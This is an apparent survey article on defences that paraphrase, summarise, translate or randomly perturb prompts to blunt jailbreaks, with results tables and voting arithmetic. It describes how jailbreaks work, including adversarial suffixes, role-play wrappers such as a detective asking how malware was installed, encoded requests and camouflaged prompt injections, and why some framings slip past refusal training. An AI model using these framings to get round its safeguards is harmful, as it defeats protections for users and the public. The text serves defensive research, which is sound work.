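# Prompt simplification as a defence against jailbreaks and adversarial prompts in large language models

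## Jailbreaks and the case for rewriting the prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Prompt simplification is a family of defences that rewrite the prompt, or infer what the user is really asking for, so that a model can judge the request in its plain form. These defences rely on the common observation that models will often refuse a request on its own even if they answer it inside a story.

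### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal does not come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers add it afterwards. In the simplest method they collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal, and adjust the model until it produces refusals to requests of that sort. They also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Without these, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, observed, the model soon refuses everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

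$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request paired with a refusal $y_r$, and $x_b$ is a harmless request paired with a helpful answer $y_a$. The function $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving the paired reply, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) sets the weight on refusing.

The formula doesn't mark which words make a request harmful. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training ties those to refusal as well. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues *refusal triggers*. To test for them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of training requests and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused under 4% of these cleaned requests, but after refusal training with $\alpha = 0.2$ it refused 71%.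 When the researchers reworded the cleaned requests to resemble the originals less and less, the rate fell to 45%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) makes the more general point that safety tuning can leave a model dependent on shallow cues instead of differences in meaning.

Shallow cues cause errors in the other direction too, and jailbreaks exploit those errors. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) wrote two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other opens by asking outright how to light the charge. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the engineering version in full and refused the blunt one. Even the way software splits text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, can have a small effect. When Jain and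 colleagues split harmful requests into unusual fragments, without adding an attack, the early chat model Vicuna complied with 11% of them instead of 6%.

Measurements of models' internal activity suggest why this happens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models have one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) examined three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Prompts reworded by another model suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and requests disguised as program code suppressed both. If this holds more widely,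 removing a persona should allow the existing harm signal to trigger a refusal, whereas a reworded request needs a rewriter that makes the harm explicit again.

It is unclear how far such findings apply to other models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse, and found that the training method, as well as the data, changes how the network computes a refusal.

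### Four kinds of attack

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism. For a defence that rewrites prompts, it is more useful to sort them into broader groups by what the rewriter would have to remove.

An *adversarial suffix* is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request. The suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested were 20 tokens long, took 500 search steps to find, and looked like gibberish. The harmful request itself is in ordinary words, so a rewriter only needs to remove the suffix.

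A *wrapper* is text around a request, such as a role, a story or a stated purpose, that makes the request look acceptable. Li, Bagchi and Wang (2024) give a mild example in *Enhancing Adversarial Resistance in LLMs with Recursion*. GPT-4o declined to explain how to install malware on a computer. It answered after the user cast it as a detective investigating a phishing fraud, who needs to know how the culprit could have installed the malware, and added an instruction about the form of the reply. They remark that a person would see the detective's question as no different from the original request.

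The whole approach rests on the intuition in that remark, which is less reliable than it looks. Real investigators do ask how malware gets onto machines, and the wording of the prompt doesn't show whether the detective is a disguise. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026) treat this as the first difficulty in *SRD-GUARD*, a recent simplification defence: a research purpose, a safety statement or a fictional setting may be a true part of a legitimate request or packaging around a harmful one, and no clear linguistic boundary separates the two.

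*Encodings* put the request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher or a less common language. The request does not appear in the prompt as readable text, so the rewriter has to decode it and cannot expose it by deleting other text.

Some attacks read like ordinary questions. The engineering version of the pyrotechnics prompt, for example, contains no story or odd string of characters and leaves its purpose unclear. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each harmless on its own. A rewriter that processes only one of these messages has nothing to remove.

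*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) calls a jailbreak *semantic* if it is written in fluent language, has normal perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model), and contains no short run of tokens whose removal would disarm it. The definition covers more than one type of jailbreak in this list, including the detective prompt and the engineering question. Since such an attack works through its meaning, a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. A rewriter can defeat the detective prompt only by removing the detective and so deliberately changing the prompt's meaning.

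### The formal set-up

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, give a notation that fits every defence of this kind. The *target model* $M$ is the model that answers the user. The *plain request* $S_0$ is what the attacker wants, stated directly. An attack method $A$ turns it into an attack prompt $S = A(S_0, M)$. A judge $J$ takes a request and a response, and returns 1 if the response fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. The attack has jailbroken the model if

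$$J(S_0, M(S)) = 1$$

A defence $D$ placed around the model makes a new, combined system, written $D \circ M$. The defence succeeds on this prompt if

$$J(S_0, (D \circ M)(S)) = 0$$

In the example, $S_0$ is the bare question about installing malware and $S$ is the detective's version. The judge compares the response with $S_0$ rather than $S$ because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the attack may have changed the surface of the prompt so much that nobody could recognise its intent. The judge has to decide whether the answer explains how to install malware, not whether it would satisfy a detective.

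Three rates follow from this. Over $n$ attack prompts, the *attack success rate* is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(S_0^i, (D \circ M)(S^i))$$

and the *defence success rate* (DSR) is $1 - \text{ASR}$. The *over-refusal rate* (ORR) is the share of legitimate prompts that the system refuses. A defence that refused every prompt would have a perfect DSR and an ORR of 100%, so neither number means much without the other.

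Success rates depend on how each experiment judges the responses. Wang, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 10 and counted any rating below 10 as a success for the defence, a generous rule. Pratap and colleagues took yes-or-no labels from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and had three people check some of them. Xue and colleagues searched the responses for stock refusal phrases. The same set of responses could yield three different success rates, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment. A defence can also count as successful without a refusal if the rewriter garbles the request and the model returns something useless.

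Wang, Wan and Wang measured the over-refusal rate (ORR) on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of legitimate prompts that look harmful. A high rate therefore shows how a system treats borderline questions, but not what share of everyday users would meet a refusal.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with *white-box* access knows every part of the system, including the numerical parameters of the models and the defence. A *grey-box* attacker doesn't know some key parts, such as the rewriter or the target model's parameters. A *black-box* attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration and grey-box robustness as the practical goal, partly because anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. They also propose measuring an attacker's strength by the amount of computation available.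 In their own tests, they allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations. By this measure, a defence that multiplies the computation an attack needs has some value even if an attacker with enough computing power could beat it.

Whether an attack adapts to the defence is a separate question from how much access the attacker has. A *static attack* is a prompt made without regard to the defence, $S = A(S_0, M)$. An *adaptive attacker* targets the defended system, $S = A(S_0, D \circ M)$. Black-box access is enough to adapt, since someone who rewords a prompt after a refusal is already doing so. Against a rewriting defence, the attacker needs a prompt that still works after it is rewritten.

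Most published tests use static attacks, sometimes for technical reasons. Wang, Bai and colleagues could run two well-known attack algorithms only against undefended models, because those algorithms need probabilities that are hard to obtain from a system with several stages. Pratap and colleagues deliberately chose static prompts, which they collected from public sources. They argued that a defence whose assumptions fail against off-the-shelf attacks cannot be justified by its strength against cleverer ones. But a defence that stops every static attack may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

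### Ways of reaching the plain request

The defences differ in how they get from $S$ back towards $S_0$. A *paraphrase* changes the wording but keeps all the content, including the detective. A *simplification* keeps only what is needed to state the prompt's aim, which should leave the question about malware. In *naming the intent*, a model first states what the user wants, then uses that statement when answering. *Backtranslation* starts from the model's draft answer and infers the request that would have produced it.

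### Five premises

The argument for simplification is that models refuse plain harmful requests fairly reliably, so a defence should turn disguised requests into plain ones that the model will then refuse. This argument depends on five premises, the first three of which must all hold for any given attack. If each held for nine attacks in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about 73% of attacks.

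1. The prompt is a plain harmful request plus something removable. Suffixes and wrappers fit this description. Encodings fit it loosely, if the rewriter can decode them, and ordinary-looking questions hardly fit it at all.

2. The rewriter recovers the plain request and the attack does not steer it. In most of these defences the rewriter is itself a language model reading the attacker's text. It may keep the detective, soften the question, or answer the prompt when it should be rewriting it. Wang, Wan and Wang instruct their rewriter neither to add aims that the prompt lacks nor to tone down harmful ones, but a model can fail to follow an instruction.

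3. The target model, or a separate scorer, refuses the plain request. Wang, Bai and colleagues assume this openly. It fails for models with little safety training, which may simply carry out the clearer instruction. Newer training methods complicate it in another way. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for the safety of the output, in place of a verdict on the user's intent. Such a model may give a safe partial answer to the wrapped and the bare request alike. That leaves less for a rewriter to add, and a defence that waits for an outright refusal has a fainter signal to read.

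4. Legitimate prompts survive the rewriting. A genuine fraud investigator who asks the detective's question loses the one detail that explains it. Prompts with no bearing on safety can suffer as well, if the rewriter drops a constraint that the user needed.

5. All this still holds when the attacker knows of the defence. Rewriting adds a component that the attacker can study and aim at. The component may raise the cost of an attack, or it may only change the shape of the prompt that works.

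## Paraphrasing a prompt to break an adversarial string

The simplest rewriting defence uses a second language model, the rewriter, to paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the target model. It is suited to countering adversarial suffixes because the search that finds them picks each token for its effect on the target model, and each suffix works only as an exact sequence. The rewriter preserves the request but tends to drop the suffix, which has no meaning to paraphrase.

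The idea comes from defences for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with small changes to the pixels. One family of these defences passes each image through a generative model, which encodes and decodes it before classification. The new image should keep the visible content and lose the attacker's changes. Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrase as the natural equivalent for text. They acknowledged that attackers with full knowledge of such image defences had overcome them by adjusting how they searched for pixel changes, though this sometimes took considerable extra computation.

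In the notation of the previous section, let $R$ be the rewriter, so that the defended system is

$$(D \circ M)(S) = M(R(S))$$

Suppose the attack prompt $S$ is the plain request $S_0$ followed by a suffix $a$. The rewriter should return $S_0'$, a rewording of the request alone:

$$R(S_0 \,\Vert\, a) \approx S_0'$$

The target model then receives a plain request, and how it responds depends on its training. If the rewriter works perfectly, the ASR should fall to the rate at which the model complies with plain harmful requests. A paraphrase defence should be judged against that rate, which may be well above zero.

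### The first results

Jain and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, as the rewriter. They gave it only the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and capped the paraphrase at 100 tokens. The attack searched for suffixes that worked on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The researchers tested the defence on both, and on Alpaca-7B, which was not used in the search.

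| Target model | Plain request, no attack | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised the ASR by 74 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed the entire increase. No attack that had failed against undefended Vicuna succeeded after paraphrasing. On Guanaco, paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 points the suffix had added. A third of the attacks still worked, almost all because Guanaco answers some harmful requests even without the suffix.

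The third premise of the previous section, that the target model refuses the plain request, fails for Alpaca. It complied with 95% of harmful requests without any attack, so the suffix could barely increase compliance and the paraphrase had almost no increase to reverse. More recent small models often have the same weakness. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of up to five billion parameters in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* and found that 37% complied with more than half of the harmful questions put to them directly. Even a paraphrase that perfectly recovers the plain request gives those models little protection.

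In two examples from Jain and colleagues, ChatGPT seems to have done slightly more than reword the prompt. It added "illegally" to a request for a plan to break into a network and steal information, and "deliberately" to a request for a script to crash a self-driving car. Vicuna refused both. Such additions may make a refusal more likely, since refusal training ties refusals partly to surface cues, but two examples are too few to show how common the additions were.

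### When the rewriter refuses

Breaking the suffix cannot explain why Alpaca's 88% is below its no-attack rate of 95%. Jain and colleagues traced the difference to the rewriter, ChatGPT, which sometimes recognised a request as harmful and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt and had no harmful request to answer. An attack on such a system has to get past the safety training of two models.

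*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini models, describes paraphrasing as an "extra layer of filtering", since the target model never sees the original text. It also warns of problems if the rewriter has a stricter policy than the target, presumably because the combined system would then refuse requests that the target model's developers meant it to answer. The paper also notes that paraphrasing adds delay, because it must finish before the main model starts. A safety classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags a problem.

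Refusals by the rewriter also make results harder to interpret. A low ASR may mean that paraphrasing broke the suffix, or that the rewriter acted as a filter. A filter could stop attacks that have no suffix, but asking the same model whether the prompt is harmful might work just as well.

Jain and colleagues also found that ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless instruction instead of rewording it. The target model then received that answer as its prompt, and Vicuna responded by thanking the user for the information. *LightDefense* (2025) uses paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 as a standard baseline, with a longer instruction to return only the paraphrase and no other information.

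### Changing the tokens and keeping the words

If a suffix depends on exact tokens, a defence could split the same text into different tokens, which is called *retokenization*. A tokenizer normally builds tokens by merging characters, then merging the results, in a learned order. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share $p$ of these merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing", or in smaller pieces. The text stays the same to a human reader, and the defence doesn't need a second language model.

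The tests covered values of $p$ from 0 to 0.8, and the results were averaged over four runs because the splits are random. The best setting for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4, which reduced the ASR from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Retokenization gave no benefit on Falcon-7B, which has a different vocabulary. The ASR there was 70% before and 78% after. Paraphrasing had reduced the ASR on Vicuna to 5%, so retokenization was a much weaker defence. One likely reason is that retokenization leaves every character of the suffix in the prompt.

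Retokenization also disturbs the request, which can have opposite effects. It can make the model less likely to refuse a plain request, as the previous section noted for Vicuna, or it can stop the model from understanding the prompt. With $p$ at 0.8, Vicuna replied to one attack prompt by asking for clarification.

Retokenization also caused the small models tested by Wang, He and colleagues to misread prompts. It reduced their average attack success rate (ASR) to about 20% for most of the twelve attack methods, and worked especially well against suffixes. But the researchers found MobiLlama-1B reading "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and giving a harmless, irrelevant answer, which the scoring counts as a successful defence. A legitimate question about identity theft could fail in the same way. Even with such misreadings counted as successes, some model families, such as StableLM, still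 had ASRs between 20% and 60%.

### Translating the prompt and back

A paraphrase can also come from a model that doesn't follow instructions, such as a translation system. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Translate to translate an English prompt through three other languages in turn and back into English. The target model receives only the final version. *Lost In Translation* (2023) had already found that round-trip translation made six older attacks on text classifiers 66% less effective on average, but that attackers could get around it.

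Yung and colleagues wanted a defence against attacks written in fluent English, which contain no gibberish to remove. They tested it mainly against PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt until another model complies. They collected 50 PAIR prompts for each of four target models (GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) and averaged the results over ten sets of translations.

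On Vicuna, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98% to 52% with one intermediate language, to about 31% with three chosen at random, and to 26% with three from outside the Indo-European family, to which English belongs. It took five random languages to match the 26%. The defence therefore stopped 73% of the attacks that had worked on Vicuna, and the average over the four models was about 70%. Llama 2's ASR fell below 5%.

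The proposed explanation is that translation generalises. A distant language may have no equivalent for a precise or roundabout English phrase, so the translation uses a broader term, and translating it back produces the most common English expression for it. In one example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving". The researchers expected safety-trained models to recognise the common expression more easily. As evidence, they found that the translated prompts were 6–7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words from outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words for learners.

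These measurements show that the vocabulary became simpler, but not that simpler vocabulary caused the refusals. Three translations in a row can also lose the detail that made a request harmful, or the part of the prompt that shaped the answer, and either loss would lower the ASR. The vocabulary explanation is indirectly supported by the previous section's finding that prompts reworded by another model suppress the target model's internal signal of harm. Putting the common word back could restore that signal. Refusals by the rewriter probably don't explain any of the improvement, because Google Translate doesn't decline to translate harmful requests.

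Translation stopped 10–30% more PAIR attacks than four kinds of rewriting by GPT-4: ordinary paraphrase, synonym substitution, changed word forms and a switch to the passive voice. GPT-4 sometimes ignored the instruction and returned the original text, and the researchers had to check its paraphrases by hand. Paraphrasing may work better than translation against suffixes. Round-trip translation stopped over 70% of suffix attacks on Vicuna, while ChatGPT's paraphrases in the earlier experiment stopped about 94%. The two experiments used different prompts, but this difference would make sense if translation tends to preserve every part of a text, including a string that a paraphrase would leave out.

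Like the other defences here, translation has a price in answer quality; GPT-4 solved fewer school mathematics problems after the round trip.

### Later tests of plain paraphrase

In the largest later comparison, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 attacks against 49 models, with and without defences. It found paraphrasing among the most robust of the nine defences tested and describes it as a "practical middle ground" between safety, computation and answer quality. Smaller open models gained more than the large commercial ones, some of which had little room to improve because their ASRs were already low. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3% with no defence.

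Shen and colleagues attribute the success of paraphrasing in that benchmark to rewriting that preserves meaning while neutralising adversarial patterns. That explains the result for suffixes, but the attacks also included fluent prompts such as role-play templates, which work through their meaning. The rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, which may have dropped parts of long templates or refused to paraphrase some prompts. A response also had to receive the maximum harmfulness score of 10 to count as a jailbreak, so a paraphrase that led to a vaguer harmful answer would have counted as a success for the defence.

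Paraphrasing did much worse in a test without jailbreaks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, gave six open models plain unsafe questions from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. In the paraphrase condition, each model reworded the question before answering. The table shows the share of unsafe questions that each model failed to reject.

| Target model | No defence | Self-paraphrase | Retokenization |
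|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 21.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 19.1% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 25.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 30.2% | 18.6% |

Self-paraphrase made five of the six models less safe, and Llama accepted four times as many unsafe questions as before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing often preserves harmful intent. That explains why the defence failed to help, but not why it made models less safe. The rewording must also have removed something that had been prompting refusals. The shallow cues described in the previous section are an obvious candidate, since a model that refuses partly because of particular words may answer when synonyms replace them.

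This is consistent with the results on Vicuna. There the suffix had raised the ASR so far that removing it outweighed any damage to the request, and a separate, better-trained model did the rewording. But a deployed system usually can't know which prompts carry a suffix. If it paraphrases everything, it also paraphrases the plain harmful requests that the target model would have refused. Jain and colleagues recommended combining paraphrasing with a detector, mainly to protect the quality of ordinary answers. The XSTest figures are also a safety reason to do so, at least when the rewriter is a small model.

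Paraphrase has done better against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that a model reads for an innocent user. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) studied injections that imitate the language of the surrounding document, such as a fake analyst comment in a financial report. Claude Haiku rewrote each document in neutral language before the target model read it. The ASR fell from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 90 trials in each condition.

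These injections are fluent, so they contain no gibberish for paraphrasing to break. Pai argues that they depend on an authoritative tone, which neutral rewriting removes while keeping the facts. The defence was less reliable on financial documents, where Llama still followed 13.3% of the injections, possibly because legitimate financial prose has the same tone and the rewriter keeps more of it. Paraphrasing can therefore remove even a fluent attack if the attack depends on its phrasing.

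### A paraphrased wrapper is still a wrapper

A wrapper's effect comes mostly from its content. A faithful paraphrase of the detective prompt from the previous section might say that someone looking into an online scam wants to know how the offender got malicious software onto the victim's machine. This changes the wording but keeps the investigator, the purpose and the request for a method. A target model that accepted the original prompt is unlikely to refuse the paraphrase.

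When paraphrasing does stop a prompt of this kind, the rewriter has usually done something other than paraphrase, such as refusing, dropping part of the story or using a blunter word for the harmful act. These departures probably account for some of the good results against fluent attacks, and they vary with the rewriter and the prompt. That would fit the audit by Pratap and colleagues, in which no defence applied to single messages gave consistent protection against semantic attacks. A more capable rewriter may even be a weaker defence, because it will keep the detective more reliably unless it is instructed to leave him out.

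## Rewriting a prompt several ways and taking a vote

A single rewrite can fail by chance, for example if the rewriter keeps part of a suffix or chooses a milder word for a harmful act. *Randomized smoothing* tries to reduce this risk. The system alters several copies of the prompt, the target model answers each one, and the majority of the answers determines whether the system refuses. The method comes from image classification, where a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the final answer.

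### Random changes to characters

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks without a language model as the rewriter. A program randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each copy of the prompt by inserting extra characters, swapping existing ones for random ones, or overwriting one continuous stretch. A judge then marks each of the target model's answers as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority.

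Adversarial suffixes rarely work against this defence. With character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Fluent prompts still work more often, since a model can read a story with a few typos. Against PAIR's fluent prompts, the defence only halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the ASR on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

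The noise also damages legitimate prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. At higher noise levels, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Let $p$ be the probability that the target model handles one altered copy of a given attack prompt safely. If $N$ copies succeed or fail independently, and a tie counts as safe, the vote comes out safe with probability

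$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} p^t (1-p)^{N-t}$$

With seven copies and $p = 0.8$, the probabilities of exactly four, five, six and seven safe copies are 0.115, 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, which add up to about 0.967. The vote reduces the chance of failure from 20% to about 3%.

Now suppose the copies all have the same meaning and the target model responds only to meaning. For each attack prompt, the model then refuses either all seven copies or none of them. If it refuses all seven for 80% of attack prompts, the system is safe 80% of the time, the same as with one copy.

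The average success rate per copy is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't show whether voting will help. That depends on how the successes are spread over the prompts. With many copies, the vote's success rate approaches the share of attack prompts for which more than half of the copies are safe. For the other prompts, voting lowers the success rate. At $p = 0.4$, seven copies give a safe result only 29% of the time.

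Statisticians express the same point as an effective number of votes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as about 2.6 independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. At those values, seven votes are worth between 1.7 and 1.03. Rewritten prompts differ from one another more than repeats of one question do, so their correlation may be lower. How much lower depends on whether the rewriting changes whatever makes the attack work.

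### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the random characters with rewrites that largely keep the meaning. They wanted a defence that would work against fluent attacks and do less harm to ordinary prompts. Their method, SemanticSmooth, can rewrite a prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting.

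The target model rewrites the prompt, following a different instruction for each type of rewrite. Its sampling is random, so ten requests for a summary give ten somewhat different summaries. The target model then answers the ten copies separately, and GPT-3.5 classifies each answer as a refusal or not. The system returns a random answer from whichever group is in the majority. A legitimate user therefore gets an answer to a rewritten prompt.

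The simplest versions use one type of rewrite for all ten copies, and another version picks types at random. The main version trains a *policy network*, a small model that reads the prompt and gives each of the seven types a probability. It consists of a ready-made sentence encoder with one added layer. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{attacks},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(S)}\big[-J(M(T(S)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{legitimate},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(S)}\big[C(M(T(S)))\big]$$

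Here $T$ is the chosen rewrite and $\pi_\theta(S)$ is the network's distribution over the seven types. $J$ is 1 if the target model complies and −1 if it refuses, while $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The network is rewarded when the target model refuses an attack or answers a legitimate prompt correctly. The reward depends on a single rewrite rather than on the vote, so training needs less computation. The training set had only 150 prompts: 50 with adversarial suffixes, 50 from PAIR and 50 ordinary instructions.

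### Results for each rewrite

The tests used 150 harmful requests and three target models, Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The attacks included suffixes, PAIR, PromptRS, which refines a prompt by random search, and two collections of handwritten jailbreaks. All the attacks were static. The table gives the ASR on Vicuna. Its last column gives the share of 541 ordinary instructions for which the answer met the requirements.

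| Rewrite (ten copies) | What it does | Suffix | PAIR | PromptRS | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 46.8% |
| Spelling | Corrects typos and grammar | 16.7% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 42.9% |
| Tense | Puts all verbs in the past | 23.3% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| Synonym | Replaces nouns and verbs | 12.0% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 37.8% |
| Translation | Puts the prompt into French | 10.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% | 30.1% |
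| Paraphrase | Rewords the whole prompt | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 40.7% |
| Format | Lays the prompt out in Markdown | 6.7% | 31.3% | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| Summary | Shortens the prompt | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Random mix | Draws on all seven equally | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Policy network | Chooses for each prompt | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 44.2% |

All seven rewrites broke most suffixes. Against the two fluent attacks, the rewrites that only changed individual words left an ASR of 50% or more, while summarising and reformatting did much better. The policy network did best against every attack in the table. It also reduced the ASR of the handwritten jailbreaks from 37% and 43% to 8% and 10%, although its training set contained none of them.

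Voting itself contributed little against fluent attacks, as the results for the random mix show. If different rewrites failed on different prompts, a vote across all seven types should have a lower ASR than the average type. It did against suffixes, at 8.7% compared with 12.9%. Against PAIR, the mix had an ASR of 46.7% and the average was 44.7%, and against PromptRS both were about 47%. In the mix, the five weaker types could outvote summarising and reformatting.

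A second comparison also suggests that rewrites of the same prompt tend to fail together. Ji and colleagues included a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 as a baseline. With GPT-3.5 also as the target, PAIR's attack success rate was 42.7% after one paraphrase and 38.7% with a vote over ten rewritten copies. For PromptRS, the figures were 24.0% and 25.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the two set-ups used different instructions, but nine extra copies should have lowered the rates more if their failures were independent. Pratap and colleagues likewise found that votes over seven rewrites of a semantic attack tended to be unanimous, either all safe or all jailbroken.

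*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) varied the number of copies in the summary version of SemanticSmooth, using encoded attacks on models that read images as well as text. The ASR was 81% with five copies and 83% with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why summarising worked best

Of the seven rewrites, summarising is the closest to simplification. It also reduced PAIR's ASR on the other two models, from 83.3% to 29.3% on Llama 2 and from 76.0% to 8.7% on GPT-3.5. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can remove fictional framing, whereas a spelling check has nothing to correct in a fluent prompt.

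Their own example only partly supports this. A PAIR prompt placed its request in a story set in a world with no laws against the crime. Vicuna's summary dropped that detail but kept the character, the plot and an instruction about how the answer should begin. Summarising shortens a wrapper but isn't designed to remove it, and how much survives depends on what the summariser treats as important.

Ji and colleagues checked 100 suffix prompts after Vicuna had paraphrased them, and found that it had dropped the suffix in only 17. In the other 83 it had turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, most often about the format of the answer or a programming language to use. This conflicts with the usual explanation, given in the previous section, that a rewriter drops the suffix because it is meaningless. People shown two such paraphrases and one of the model's answers could pick the matching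 paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the suffixes seem to carry some meaning for Vicuna. Putting that meaning into ordinary words still made them much less effective, which suggests that the exact tokens mattered more.

Summarising legitimate prompts reduced the share of instructions followed from 46.8% to 29.1% on Vicuna and from 64.3% to 44.3% on GPT-3.5, probably because a summary can lose the detailed requirements that this benchmark checks. The policy network avoided most of this loss. According to Ji, Hou and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same work, the network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attack prompts, and spelling and tense changes for legitimate ones. In effect, it had learned to detect attacks. An attack that it classed as legitimate would get a spelling check, which was the weakest of the seven rewriting methods against PAIR.

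The defence also weakened when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended system. On Vicuna, the ASR was 36.0% with the policy network and 41.3% with summaries alone. On one graphics processor, Vicuna took 51 seconds with the full method, compared with 0.7 seconds without a defence. Using four processors in parallel reduced the 51 seconds to 3.4.

### Disturbing the copies, then repairing them

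Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two approaches in four steps:

1. Disturb each copy at random, by changing characters as SmoothLLM does or by inserting, deleting or replacing words.
2. Repair each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, chosen at random or by a policy network.
3. Answer every repaired copy and judge whether each answer is a refusal.
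4. Return one of the refusals if at least half of the answers are refusals. Otherwise, answer the user's original question.

The repair step is included because models are trained on little scrambled text and may respond to it unpredictably. In one example, where the prompt asked for a letter written entirely in lowercase, Vicuna met the requirement when given the repaired prompt but not the disturbed one. The last step also helps legitimate users, who get an answer to their own wording.

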